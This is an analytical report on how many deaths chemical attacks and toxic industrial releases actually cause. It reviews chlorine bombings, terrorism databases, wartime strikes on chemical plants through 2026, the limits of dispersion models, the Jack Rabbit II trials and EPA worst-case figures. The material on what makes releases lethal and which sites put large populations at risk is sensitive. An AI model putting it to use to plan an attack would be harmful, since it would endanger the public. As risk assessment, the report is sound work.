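The February and April attacks killed 37 people. The blast killed all five people who died on 20 February, so chlorine could have killed at most 32. The true number is probably much lower, because American officials at the time attributed most of the deaths to the explosions. Truck bombs without chemicals often killed dozens of people in Iraq.

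Jones and colleagues conclude that chlorine used as a weapon causes significant death and injury. Their figures, which show about 570 people affected across these attacks, support the claim about injury but provide little evidence of deaths from gas. They are also careless with other numbers, putting the Graniteville release at 90 tons, which is about the railcar's full load and well above the amount that investigators believe escaped.

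Counting all 37 deaths as chemical would make chlorine look much deadlier in Iraq than it was in Syria. The six bombings in the table would average at least six deaths each, compared with less than one per chlorine attack in Syria. The explosives could account for most or all of this difference.

### The typical attack by a group without a state

Databases of attacks by non-state groups give a better idea of the usual toll than famous cases do. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, analysed 353 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database. For every type of chemical, including nerve agents and chlorine, the most common number of deaths per incident was zero, as was the most common number of injuries.

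The largest toll in the database for a single incident is 200 deaths, from a chemical that nobody could classify. The largest for chlorine is 36. These figures may include people killed by other means, such as the explosion of a bomb that also contained chlorine, because the database counts everyone who died in an incident.

Other figures in the study are less useful. The overall totals in its text are lower than the figures for some single incidents in its table, so at least one set of numbers is wrong. The columns labelled as averages cannot be averages. They appear to give the share of incidents in which anyone died or was hurt. For deaths, that share is 18% for nerve agents and related pesticides and 13% for chlorine, which is consistent with a typical toll of zero.

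*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a different database, which covers ideologically motivated groups and individuals from 1990 to 2020. The database records 434 chemical events with 965 deaths and 7,540 injuries, or 2.2 deaths and 17.4 injuries per event. Biological events were much less deadly, with 19 deaths in 123 events.

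These averages include plots and threats, so they would be higher if they counted only events in which someone released a chemical. But a few deadly incidents raise them, so a typical attack could still have killed nobody. Not all of the database's 20 sarin events were attacks with sarin, because it records the chemical that an attacker intended to use. It also relies on public reports and probably misses events in countries with little independent news coverage.

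The injury total depends heavily on how the compilers counted injuries from the Tokyo subway attack. Tin and colleagues report that Iraq had the highest average, at 46.7 injuries per event. Japan had 40 events, so if its average was lower than Iraq's, they caused fewer than 1,870 recorded injuries in total. The database must therefore exclude most of the 5,500 people who sought care after the attack. Counting them all as injured would add at least 3,600 injuries and raise the average for all 434 events from about 17 to at least 25.

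Islamic State's attacks in Syria also caused few deaths. The group controlled territory and used sulfur mustard, a chemical warfare agent, but the Syrian Network for Human Rights attributes 132 injuries and no deaths to the group's five recorded attacks there.

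## Attacks on chemical facilities

Islamic State probably harmed more people by setting fire to an Iraqi sulfur plant than with its mustard attacks in Syria. About 1,000 people sought treatment after the fire, which may have killed two. In the best-documented attacks on chemical facilities since 1990, toxic exposure killed at most a handful of people, and explosions and other violence killed more.

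These attacks struck chemicals where companies made or stored them, unlike the chlorine truck bombs in Iraq. The table lists deaths from toxic exposure separately from other deaths where the reports give enough detail.

| Attack | Deaths from toxic exposure | Other deaths | Injured or treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, France, 2015 | 0 | 1 | A few, slightly |
| Al-Mishraq, Iraq, 2016 | 0 or 2 | None reported | About 1,000 |
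| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 (cyberattack) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sumy, Ukraine, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Dorogobuzh, Russia, February 2026 | 0 or 2 | 7 or 5 | 10 |
| Mahshahr, Iran, April 2026 | Not separated | 5 from all causes | 170 |
| Manevychi, Ukraine, October 2026 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

### Croatia, Iraq and France

Schierow (2005), in *Chemical Facility Security*, a report for the US Congress, writes that attackers in the 1990s tried to use explosives to release chemicals from industrial sites, mostly in war zones such as Croatia. The Croatian targets, attacked during the war there in the early 1990s, included a fertiliser plant, pesticide plants and a pharmaceutical factory, all close to populated areas. Schierow gives no casualty figures for these attacks.

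Other accounts describe pollution. The abstract of *The chemical war in Croatia*, a medical article, reports that wrecked industry around Sisak and Osijek released toxic substances into soil and rivers between October 1991 and January 1992. The poisonings it mentions came from phosphorus munitions. Croatia's government also asked the United Nations Industrial Development Organization to send experts because damaged chemical plants and power systems were discharging hazardous substances. Some gas deaths may have gone unrecorded during the war, but Croatian doctors were writing about its chemical effects at the time and would probably have noticed a release that killed hundreds of people in a town.

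The best-documented toxic release from an attack on a chemical site took place at Al-Mishraq, south of Mosul, in October 2016. Islamic State set fire to the sulfur works there as Iraqi forces advanced, sending sulfur dioxide and hydrogen sulfide over nearby towns. *The 2016 Al-Mishraq Sulphur Plant Fire* (Björnham, Grahn and colleagues, 2017) compares the release's intensity to that of a minor volcanic eruption.

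Reports disagree on whether anyone died. Dawn's *Two killed, many ill from sulphur plant fumes near Mosul* (2016), an AFP report, says the fumes killed two civilians. Iraq Body Count's *Two by suffocation in Qayyarah, south of Mosul* also records two deaths, but AFP is one of its two sources, so it adds little independent support. Hospital sources in Qayyarah, the nearest town, reported no deaths, according to Gulf Times' *Many treated for breathing problems south of Mosul* (2016). Both accounts could be correct if the two victims died before reaching the hospital.

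Qayyarah's hospital examined at least 500 people within two days, and its staff soon said they had treated nearly 1,000. UN Environment later reported more than 1,000 cases of suffocation at health centres in three towns. None of these reports separates serious injuries from slight ones. Even if every patient had been gravely injured, the total would have been below the thousands required by OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

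The 2016 fire released far more gas than the industrial accidents, but at most two deaths were reported. NASA's *Sulfur Dioxide Spreads Over Iraq* estimates that an earlier fire at the same works, in 2003, released roughly 600,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide over a month. If the 2016 fire released only 1% as much, it released 6,000 tonnes, which is 150 times the mass of gas that escaped at Bhopal.

Fighting in the same area also caused a chlorine leak at a water plant on 23 October 2016. About 100 civilians sought treatment, according to UN Environment.

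In France, a delivery driver murdered his employer on 26 June 2015 and then attacked an industrial gas plant at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, near Lyon. He caused an explosion, but no toxic gas escaped. The employer was the only person killed. Writers often cite this terrorist attack on a chemical site, but it provides no evidence about how many people a toxic release would harm.

### Ukraine, Russia and Iran

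Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought fighting to a country with a large chemical industry. On 21 March 2022, shelling caused an ammonia leak at the Sumykhimprom plant on the edge of Sumy. The regional governor said the leak affected an area with a radius of about 2.5 km, including a village. Emergency workers stopped the leak within hours and reported no victims, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *State Emergency Service on Sumykhimprom shelling* (2022), but Espreso's *Ammonia leaked at Sumy "Khimprom", an employee of the enterprise was injured* reports one injury. As with the evacuation at Graniteville, the size of the announced area was a poor measure of harm.

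On 31 May 2022 an air strike in Sievierodonetsk blew up a container of nitric acid. Chemistry World reported a huge toxic cloud and said that officials had urged residents to stay at home. Casualty reports from the city need particular caution. *Examples of environmental harm in Ukraine*, by CEOBS, a British group that studies the environmental effects of war, describes a propaganda battle over the city's Azot chemical works. Disinformation about the plant drew on both real and imagined dangers, and little public footage was available to check it.

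The deadliest of these attacks was a Ukrainian drone strike on a fertiliser plant at Dorogobuzh, in Russia's Smolensk region, on 25 February 2026. Russian officials reported seven deaths and ten injuries, according to TRT World's *Multiple dead in Ukrainian attack on Russian fertiliser facility*, and attributed them to explosives. But *В Смоленской области РФ разлился аммиак* (2026), a summary of Russian reporting by the Belarusian outlet Charter 97, cites emergency workers who told the news channel Astra that two of the dead, both rescuers, had died of ammonia poisoning.

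The same sources said that the strike had damaged a tank holding 1,900 tonnes of ammonia, more than five times the amount that escaped at Minot, and that officials had not mentioned the damage. The authorities evacuated a nearby village and let residents return the next day, saying that air tests had found no excess of harmful substances. This suggests that little ammonia reached the village, but the evidence is not strong because it comes from the officials accused of concealing the leak. Nobody has published an estimate of how much escaped.

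Strikes on chemical plants have become common since then. By May 2026 Ukraine had attacked Nevinnomyssk Azot, a large Russian ammonia producer, at least seven times, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Major Russian oil refinery in Nizhny Novgorod hit by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Russia reports attack on plant in Stavropol Krai* describes another attack there in late November. Reuters' *Ukraine hits Russian chemical plant again in heavy overnight drone attack* (2026) reports two strikes on a plant in the Tula region in June and an injury to one woman somewhere in the region. Drones hit Dorogobuzh again on 20 November and apparently started a fire, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian fertilizer plant that also makes components for explosives* (2026). None of these reports describes a toxic release.

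Recent Russian strikes on Ukraine have had similar results. Interfax-Ukraine's *Hazardous chemical leak occurs in Poltava region due to enemy attacks* reports that a hazardous chemical leaked from a site in the region in August 2026, but emergency workers sealed the containers and declared the danger over. In October a strike on a fruit-processing business in Manevychi killed one person and injured eight. Interfax-Ukraine's *No ammonia leak threat in Volyn region after Russian strikes* reports that officials said the ammonia tank there was undamaged, so these should not count as toxic casualties. Around 1 December Russia claimed to have hit a chemical plant in Cherkasy, where three people were injured, but Fakti.bg's *Moscow claims that the Azot plant in Cherkasy was hit* found no independent confirmation.

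The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 damaged more chemical sites. In October, Iran's representative to the OPCW said American attacks had damaged 60 petrochemical complexes and 51 pharmaceutical sites, according to Sputnik Iran's *هشدار نسبت به پیامدهای حملات آمریکا به 111 مجتمع پتروشیمی و دارویی* (2026). The count comes from one side in the war and was reported by Russian state media.

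The highest casualty figure, 5 killed and 170 injured, comes from strikes on the Mahshahr petrochemical zone in April. News' *5 killed, 170 injured in US-Israeli attack on several petrochemical facilities* (2026), citing Iranian state media, reports that most of the injured went home after outpatient care, but does not give the causes of death or injury. The strikes stopped production across a complex of more than 50 plants, according to i24NEWS's *Iran petrochemical complex shut down after Israeli strike*, so severe industrial damage does not necessarily cause many toxic casualties.

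Other strikes in Iran apparently harmed nobody. The director of a petrochemical plant in Tabriz reported no toxic release after an air attack in March, according to News.ru's *В Тебризе атаковано нефтехимическое предприятие*. *Israeli airstrike hits Iranian petrochemical facility, says official* (Solmaz, 2026) reports no casualties from a strike on a Mahshahr plant in June. Both reports came soon after the attacks and could have missed later casualties.

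### Databases and cyberattacks

*Analysis of physical and cyber security-related events* (Casson Moreno, Reniers and colleagues, 2018) covers 300 deliberate acts, including thefts and vandalism, against chemical plants, pipelines, power stations and related sites between 1970 and 2017. In 110 of them, hazardous chemicals were released into air, water or soil. Fewer than 10% of the 300 events killed anyone.

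Of the 913 deaths in the database, 85% occurred at oil and gas pipelines. Two disasters in Nigeria in 2006, when people were tapping pipelines for fuel, killed more than 500. All other sectors combined had about 137 deaths. Seven fatal events took place at chemical and petrochemical sites and 12 in power production or transport. Each of those 12 killed at least one person, so the seven at chemical and petrochemical sites killed at most about 125. Casson Moreno and colleagues do not separate toxic exposure from fire and explosion, so the number killed by toxic exposure could be much smaller.

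The database records toxic injuries poorly. It lists only 247 injuries from all causes, far fewer than the number of patients at Al-Mishraq, although it covers the period of that fire. Either it omits the fire or it does not count most of the people treated. Most of its events come from European and American accident registers and a terrorism database, and these sources may miss plants damaged in wars.

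No publicly known cyberattack has caused a fatal toxic release. The best-known cyberattack on a chemical site involved Triton, malware that reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The plant shut down, and there was no release.

Casson Moreno and colleagues attribute about 1% of the deaths in their database, or roughly nine, to cyberattacks. They report that most casualties from cyberattacks occurred in power production, and they identify no fatal toxic release among these attacks. Some public evaluations of AI models include simulated industrial control systems, which makes them relevant to such attacks, but they do not show that a model could cause a deadly chemical release.

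### Two readings of the low tolls

The tolls may be low because killing many people by sabotaging a chemical site is difficult, or because attackers see little reason to try. Alternatively, few attackers may have made a serious attempt, in which case the record contains little evidence about rare outcomes far worse than the usual ones.

The peacetime record suggests that few groups have been interested in sabotaging chemical facilities. The FBI counted 353 known or suspected terrorist acts in the United States between 1980 and 2001, and Schierow reports that only a few involved chemical facilities. If sabotage were attractive but difficult, there should be many failed attempts. The rarity of attacks is reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen if a capable group chose to make one.

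In 2005, Schierow accepted part of each explanation, estimating that the near-term risk was low because there had been few attempts, but also citing the lack of precedents as one reason the risk was hard to assess. Well-armed states have since carried out many attacks in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and none is known to have caused a mass poisoning. Iran had a strong motive to publicise any such poisoning at the OPCW.

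How much reassurance this gives depends on which attacks count as attempts. Suppose that each attempt has the same probability p of killing thousands of people through toxic exposure, and that n independent attempts have all failed to do so. The highest value of p that is consistent with this record, at the usual 95% level, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 300 events in the database count, p is at most about 1%. Based on the 60 damaged complexes that Iran reports, it would be at most about 5%. But if only five attackers had seriously tried to cause a mass poisoning, p could be as high as 45%. The number of serious attempts is unknown, and many of the 300 events were thefts or vandalism, which provide little evidence about a determined attacker.

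Most wartime strikes are also poor evidence about such attempts. Ukraine and Israel have described their targets as suppliers of explosives or weapons, and an army can stop production without releasing gas. Some of the damaged plants may have held little toxic material. The attacks were not independent either, since many hit the same sites or were part of one campaign. For these reasons, the record of attacks doesn't justify the 5% limit.

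However, dismissing every attack with a low toll as not serious would be wrong, because then no evidence could count against the danger. The gas from the fire at Al-Mishraq was equally poisonous whatever Islamic State intended, so the fire is evidence about the consequences of a release. Like most accidents, it suggests that even a very large release can kill few people. Dorogobuzh suggests the same, but less clearly, because nobody knows how much ammonia escaped.

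This evidence supports a low estimate for a typical attack but cannot rule out a disaster. Before December 1984, the worst industrial gas releases had killed dozens of people, and a forecast based on them would not have predicted a disaster as deadly as Bhopal. Attacks on chemical sites have been far rarer than accidents, so past attacks are an even weaker guide to the worst case. If Union Carbide's disputed claim of sabotage at Bhopal were true, the record would include one attack that killed thousands.

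## Why dispersion models predict more deaths than accidents cause

Models used in planning for large chlorine releases tend to predict far more deaths than real accidents cause. Six standard models implied that the gas at Graniteville would kill everyone within 1 km, but only six of the roughly 180 people in the mill beside the ruptured railcar died.

### The steps behind a modelled death toll

A modelled death toll comes at the end of a chain of calculations. Hanna and Chang, in *Gaps in Toxic Industrial Chemical (TIC) Model Systems*, a 2008 conference paper, describe the chain and its weak points. Once the modeller has chosen a scenario, there are four things to estimate:

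1. How much escapes. A source model estimates how fast the chemical leaves its container and how much of it becomes gas. Chlorine travels as a liquid under pressure, and when it escapes, part of it turns to gas at once while the rest forms droplets or a pool. Hanna and Chang call this one of the harder problems in fluid dynamics, even for a perfectly round hole.
2. How the cloud spreads. The dispersion model gives a concentration for each place and time. Chlorine is heavier than air and at first spreads along the ground, so it needs a special "dense gas" model.
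3. Who inhales the gas. The modeller needs to know where people are, how long they stay there and how quickly outside air enters the buildings they are in.
4. What the exposure does. A toxicity model converts the concentration and the time into a chance of death.

The expected death toll is then a sum over all the places that the cloud reaches:

deaths = sum of (people at each place × chance that the exposure there kills them)

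Errors at different stages multiply. Suppose a release actually kills ten people, and a modeller overestimates each stage's effect on the death toll by the invented factors below.

| Stage | Overestimate | Predicted deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that escapes | 1.5 times | 15 |
| Spread of the cloud | 2 times | 30 |
| People who inhale the gas | 2.5 times | 75 |
| Toxicity | 2 times | 150 |

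No single error is larger than a factor of 2.5, but the final number is 15 times too high.

Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. If each of four stages were wrong by a factor of two, with high and low equally likely, the combined error would typically be a factor of about four. If all four were too high, it would be a factor of 16. Errors that are all too high are a real danger in safety work, because a modeller who is unsure of a value usually picks the more cautious one. Each choice may be sensible, but together they do not produce a best estimate.

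### Six models and three accidents

In *Comparison of Six Widely-Used Dense Gas Dispersion Models for Three Actual Railcar Accidents*, Hanna and colleagues (2008) tested the second stage on the chlorine releases at Festus, Macdona and Graniteville. They used public records and calculations to estimate how fast the chlorine had escaped, and gave all six models the same rates. The models then predicted the ten-minute average concentration along the centre of the cloud, at distances from 100 m to 10 km. Their predictions were usually within a factor of two of each other.

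As Hanna and Chang point out, all six models left out uneven ground and the loss of chlorine to surfaces and chemical reactions, so they could all be wrong in the same way despite agreeing. Nobody measured chlorine in the air during the accidents, so casualties and visible damage are the only checks on the models.

For Graniteville, all six models predicted more than 2,000 parts per million (ppm) of chlorine at 1 km and more than 20 ppm at 10 km. Hanna and Chang say that, by the usual health standards, everyone within 1 km would have died and everyone within 10 km would have had some health effect. They say the actual deaths in the accidents occurred within 100 m of the source.

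The published casualty records do not confirm the figure of 100 m. The Federal Highway Administration's list of the nine dead gives no distances. The eight who were at work may well have been that close, but the list does not give the location of the ninth person's home. Hanna and Chang also apply the figure to Festus, where nobody died.

"Everyone within 1 km" is also imprecise, because the predictions were for the centre of the cloud, and a cloud covers only part of the circle around its source. It is fairer to say that the models predicted death for everyone in the cloud's path up to 1 km from the source.

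Even on this reading, the models implied far too many deaths. The evacuation zone extended a mile (1.6 km) from the release and held about 5,400 people. If their homes were spread evenly, about 2,100 lived within 1 km. A cloud that covered a tenth of the area within 1 km would have reached about 210 people, 23 times the number who died. The true ratio could be much higher or lower, because nobody has published a map of where people were.

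### Proposed reasons for the gap

Part of the error may come from the first stage. If the CDC is right that at least two-thirds of the chlorine at Macdona never spread as gas, a model that starts with the whole amount overestimates the gas by at least a factor of three. This cannot explain the error at Graniteville, where estimates of the release differ by less than a factor of 1.5.

How quickly the gas leaves the site also matters. A very large release can form a cold, dense cloud that Hanna and Chang call a "mist pool". Air flowing over the cloud carries chlorine away slowly, so people farther away are exposed to lower concentrations for longer. In 2008, a US Department of Homeland Security panel suspected that the standard models handled this stage badly. The department's first field trials, in 2010, gave some support to this idea. The slides *Jack Rabbit II* (2016) report that the dense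 gas resisted mixing at first and stayed near the point of release.

Hanna and Chang give the most space to surface loss, which modellers call deposition. Chlorine is very reactive, so soil, plants and other surfaces remove it from the air that touches them. Modellers describe the rate with a deposition velocity, v:

chlorine lost per square metre per second = v × concentration at the ground

Published deposition velocities for chlorine are a few centimetres per second at most, but they have a large effect. In a well-mixed cloud of depth h, the fraction of gas left after time t is e^(−vt/h), where v is the deposition velocity. In a hypothetical cloud 10 m deep, 41% of the chlorine remains after 15 minutes if v is 1 cm per second, but only 7% if v is 3 cm per second. Hanna and Chang conclude that ignoring such losses can make predicted concentrations several orders of magnitude too high beyond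 a few hundred metres.

Few people have measured deposition velocities for industrial chemicals, and a widely cited table appears to use one assumed value for many reactive gases, including chlorine. Surfaces close to a large release may take up so much chlorine that they stop absorbing it. Surface loss therefore better explains why people hundreds of metres away survived than why most workers in the mill next door did.

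Chemical reactions in the air also remove some chlorine. By default, many models remove 63% of a reactive gas in an hour. At that rate, only 8% would be gone after five minutes, too little to save anyone close to the release.

Most standard models also treat the ground as flat and empty, but real sites have slopes, trees and buildings. In calculations that include buildings, the buildings slow the cloud and mix it upwards into cleaner air. Slopes can move a heavy gas in a different direction from the wind, so it may miss the people in its predicted path and reach others. Ignoring slopes therefore makes a prediction less accurate, but not always too high.

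Being indoors can greatly reduce exposure, particularly when a cloud passes quickly. *Acute health effects of accidental chlorine gas exposure*, a study of a leak in South Korea, cautions against using distance to estimate exposure, since a worker in a closed room would have inhaled little chlorine even within 100 m, but nobody had measured the air in such a room. Being indoors does not guarantee safety, as six people died at the Graniteville mill and most of Bhopal's victims were at home in bed.

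The last stage, toxicity, relies on a few human cases and a few experiments on rats, pigs and other animals. Committees that set exposure limits from such data often add a margin of safety. One official US guideline for chlorine is 20 ppm for an hour, the level above which the general public, including unusually sensitive people, *could* suffer life-threatening effects. The guideline helps officials decide whom to warn, but an analyst who counts everyone exposed above that level as dead will greatly overestimate deaths.

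Toxicity can also enlarge errors from earlier stages. Many models estimate the chance of death from a toxic load:

toxic load = (concentration)ⁿ × time

For many gases, n is greater than one. If n is 2, overestimating the concentration by a factor of two overestimates the load by a factor of four.

### Reconstructing the Graniteville cloud

During the Graniteville accident, the Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in the same county, ran models for the emergency managers. It later repeated the work with a finer simulation of the local wind. *Modeling Dispersion from Chemicals Released After a Train Collision in Graniteville* reports that the results agreed with the deaths in the immediate area and with the visible damage to vegetation.

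In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Chlorine Transport and Fate Following a Large Environmental Release* (2011), Buckley, Hunter and colleagues tested how the loss of chlorine to surfaces affects a model's predictions. They ran the same model with deposition velocities of 0, 1 and 3 cm per second, then compared each result with bleached vegetation and with state records that graded people's exposure from none to extreme. The predicted area of dangerous exposure shrank considerably as the deposition velocity rose, and 1 cm per second generally fitted best.

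With that deposition velocity, all nine deaths fell inside the area where the model predicted concentrations above 500 ppm. This is a weak test of a predicted death toll, though Buckley and colleagues treat it as confirmation. They do not say how many other people were in the same area and survived. They also chose the deposition velocity by comparing the results with the casualties, which partly explains the good fit. An independent test would apply the same value to a different accident.

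The model estimated that about 11 kg of chlorine, or 0.02% of the release, entered the surface water. It probably underestimated how much reached a nearby creek, because some of the fish that died there belonged to species that should have survived the calculated concentrations. The share was so small that the error would hardly have changed the amount left in the air.

Jani, Wilson and colleagues assessed another reconstruction in *Assessment of an Irritant Gas Plume Model for Epidemiologic Study* (2017). The predicted cloud matched the pattern of bleached plants and corroded metal within 2 km of the railcar and, fairly well, the locations of dead and injured animals. The predicted number of human casualties differed from the actual count, mainly because buildings shielded people, according to Jani and colleagues.

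Their data on dogs support this explanation. They estimated each dog's exposure from its injuries and compared it with the model's estimate for the same place. Excluding dogs that had been indoors improved the agreement. This suggests that the model predicted the gas's location reasonably well but overestimated how much reached anyone indoors, although data on dogs cannot establish how well a house protects people.

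### The Jack Rabbit II trials

Reconstructions still lack measurements of the gas itself. To get such measurements, the Department of Homeland Security led deliberate chlorine releases in 2015 and 2016 at Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in the Utah desert. *Overview of the Jack Rabbit II (JR II) Field Experiments* (Fox, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) introduces a journal issue on the results.

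The trials were held partly because model predictions did not match the accident record. In *Jack Rabbit II Inter-model Comparison Exercise*, Chang, Hanna and Mazzola (2019) ask, "Are models wrong, or do we run models wrong?" They note that past accidents caused fewer than ten casualties each, while models often predicted many more. They must mean deaths, because the Graniteville accident alone injured hundreds of people.

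The nine trials each released between about 4.5 and 18 tonnes. The largest was a third the size of the Graniteville release, but most earlier good-quality data had come from much smaller experiments, according to *Jack Rabbit II Chlorine Release Experiments*, a report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In 2015 the team surrounded the tank with shipping containers to imitate a built-up area, and in 2016 it worked on open ground. Sensors recorded the gas as far as 11 km away. Other aims included measuring how chlorine enters buildings and vehicles and whether it damages responders' equipment (HSE slides, 2019).

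*Dispersion model predictions of the Jack Rabbit II chlorine experiments* (McKenna, Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues, 2016) compares predictions from two respected models, made before the trials. The predictions were deliberately cautious because the researchers wanted to place sensors where the gas would not overwhelm them. At 1 km, one model's peak concentration was about 20 times the other's. The researchers thought this was probably because the model with the higher result ignored how the cloud from a short release thins along its direction of travel.

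After the trials, scientists in seven countries ran 17 models on three of the nine releases. Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues (2021) reported in *Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models* that the models as a group generally predicted peak concentrations to within a factor of two. Individual models varied widely. At any one distance, the highest prediction was roughly 30 times the lowest, and five or six models were consistently better than the rest. The typical model also made the cloud about 50% too wide, which would put too many people inside it.

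The comparison was easier for the modelling teams than a real emergency would be. Organisers gave them the release rate and the weather, which nobody knows accurately during an accident. At Macdona, responders did not learn that chlorine was involved until they arrived, and they could not get close enough to see the hole. Some of the teams had also seen the trial data beforehand, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. In six of 18 cases, the sensor with the peak reading had reached its limit, so the true peak was probably higher than the number used to judge the models.

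The main result holds despite these problems. Hanna, Mazzola and colleagues (2021) reviewed progress since the 2008 paper in *Gaps in Toxic Industrial Chemical Model Systems* and concluded that the dispersion models have no large average bias. The dispersion models are therefore less likely to be the reason that calculations for Festus, Macdona and Graniteville overestimate deaths. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the models of surface loss and health effects may still need improvement.

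The trial data allow a rough estimate of how much error is left to explain. Chang and colleagues report that the peak concentration fell with distance x approximately as

C ∝ x^(−5/3)

Under this rule, a model that predicts twice the true concentrations makes the distance to any given concentration 2^(3/5), or about 1.5, times the true distance. Correcting the error would shorten a 1 km zone to about 660 m. Shortening the 1 km zone to 100 m would require concentrations 10^(5/3), or about 46, times lower. An ordinary dispersion error of a factor of two could not account for that, but three separate errors of a factor of about 3.6 each could, for example in surface loss, protection by buildings and toxicity. The rule comes from measurements at 200 m and beyond, so the figure of 46 is only a rough estimate.

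The Jack Rabbit II trials could not properly test those three explanations. Mazzola and colleagues warn that very little chlorine was lost to the bare desert surface, and they expect significant losses at a site with vegetation or rich soil. Models that ignore such losses did well in the desert, which fits the surface-loss explanation but does not show how large the losses were in a South Carolina town. The trials also could not test toxicity, and the 2021 review still lists the movement of gas inside buildings as a gap in knowledge.

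Later evaluations have mostly confirmed the result for dispersion. HSE concluded in 2022 that its model, DRIFT, was reliable for large chlorine releases. In an earlier HSE comparison, DRIFT gave shorter danger distances than the 1970s model it replaced for the same chemicals and scenarios.

In the most recent exercise, on ammonia, 21 groups submitted 27 sets of predictions between 2021 and 2024 for field trials from the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Jack Rabbit III*, a page from ADMLC, a British committee on dispersion modelling. The final paper appeared in 2025, and the work has informed plans for new ammonia trials in the United States. Like its predecessor, the exercise did not test the later stages of the chain.

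### Would a city be different?

Defenders of the high estimates can reply that the three accidents happened where few people lived. Hanna and Chang themselves call the sites rural. A cloud that kills nine people in a small town could kill many more in a city, so the low toll at Graniteville would be weak evidence about the worst case.

A model that exaggerates the size of the deadly area does so at any population density, so the reply is right that more people would be near the release but is weaker as a defence of the models. A circle with a radius of 1 km has 100 times the area of one with a radius of 100 m. In a district with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, about 31,000 people live within 1 km of the release and about 300 within 100 m. The predicted distance can therefore matter more than the choice of a city in determining whether a calculation gives hundreds of deaths or tens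 of thousands.

"Rural" also describes Graniteville poorly, because the mill's night shift was a dense group of people very close to a large release. Nearly all of them survived.

The 100 m distance for chlorine deaths is an approximation from two fatal accidents, and the casualty records do not confirm it even for those. A different release could kill over a larger area, as methyl isocyanate did at Bhopal. Bhopal cannot show whether models also overpredict deaths in a crowded city. Plume models of that night were very imprecise because there was too little local weather data, according to *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters*, and the death toll to compare them against is disputed.

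The Graniteville evidence is a good reason to doubt a prediction of tens of thousands of deaths from a single railcar. However, dividing a city estimate by 23, the rough ratio for Graniteville, would not give the correct number, because buildings, ground surfaces and the number of people indoors differ from place to place, and nobody has tested these parts of the prediction well.

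## EPA worst-case scenarios and the population at risk

In 2003, the United States had 123 facilities that each had more than a million people living in the area that a worst-case toxic release might reach. These population figures do not estimate deaths or injuries.

### What a facility must calculate

Congress ordered the Risk Management Program in 1990, after Bhopal and a series of large chemical accidents in the United States. It applies to fixed sites that hold more than a set quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals. Each site must send the EPA a plan that includes its accident history, its safety measures and an estimate of how far a hypothetical release could reach. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000) describes the worst-case calculation. For a toxic gas, it has three steps:

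1. **The release.** The facility assumes that the whole contents of its largest tank or pipe escape quickly. The rule prescribes weather in which a cloud travels a long way before it thins. Safety systems that need people, power or moving parts must be assumed to fail, but the facility may allow for passive protection such as a containment wall.
2. **The distance.** A dispersion model or a published table gives the distance at which the gas thins to a set concentration, called the endpoint.
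3. **The people.** The facility draws a circle with that distance as its radius and counts the residents inside. This is the population at risk.

The calculation says nothing about how likely a release is. In effect, it treats a worst-case release as equally likely everywhere.

Beyond the distance to the endpoint, a person could be exposed for a short time without serious irreversible injury. The endpoint therefore marks possible serious harm rather than death. For chlorine, it is 3 ppm, well below the 20 ppm at which an hour's exposure could start to threaten the lives of unusually sensitive people.

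By the approximate rule from the Jack Rabbit II trials, the distance to 3 ppm is about (20/3)^(3/5), or 3.1, times the distance to 20 ppm, so the 3 ppm circle has nearly ten times the area of the 20 ppm circle. If residents were spread evenly, about 90% of the population at risk would live beyond the 20 ppm distance. These estimates are rough, because facilities use other models and the trials took place in a desert.

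A cloud also covers only part of the circle, because it travels with the wind. Suppose that 1.2 million people live inside a facility's circle, and that a cloud covers a 30-degree wedge of it. These numbers are invented. With an even spread of residents, the number beneath the cloud is

1,200,000 × 30/360 = 100,000

Only some of those 100,000 would be injured, because many would be near the edge of the cloud or far from the source, and others would be indoors or would leave in time. If one in 20 were injured and one in 50 of the injured died, there would be 5,000 injuries and 100 deaths. Those two fractions are also invented, and different ones would give a very different toll, but the population at risk would still be 1.2 million.

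In a real city, the number of people under the cloud could be well above or below 100,000, depending on which districts were downwind. The count also covers only residents, so it can miss commuters and workers. Eight of the nine people who died at Graniteville were at work. The railcar there would not have appeared in the program's data, because the program covers fixed sites, not trains in transit.

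### The 123 facilities

The figure of 123 comes from EPA data in GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003), a report by the office that audits federal programs for Congress. The report divides the facilities by population at risk:

| Residents inside the worst-case circle | Facilities |
|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 123 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | About 600 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | About 2,300 |
| All other covered facilities | About 12,000 |

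The 123 facilities were less than 1% of the roughly 15,000 then in the program. "Chemical facility" is a broad term here, since chemical manufacturing accounted for only 18% of the industrial processes covered, compared with 31% for farming, fertiliser and pesticides.

Adding up the populations of the 123 circles would overstate the number of people at risk, because circles around neighbouring sites overlap and some residents would be counted several times. The sum is at least 123 million, which was more than 40% of the country's population at the time.

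The wording became looser as people repeated the figure. GAO wrote in 2003 that more than a million people near each site "could be at risk of exposure to a cloud of toxic gas". In February 2004, a GAO official describing the same data told a congressional hearing that the 123 plants "could each potentially expose more than a million people" (Stephenson 2004, *Homeland Security*). This wording suggests that a single release would reach everyone in the circle.

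Within days of the first report, *How secure are chemical plants?* (2003), in the trade magazine ISHN, made a different mistake. It correctly described the million people as being at risk, but wrote that "another 700" facilities could each threaten at least 100,000 people, when GAO's figure of 700 already included the 123 that could each threaten a million.

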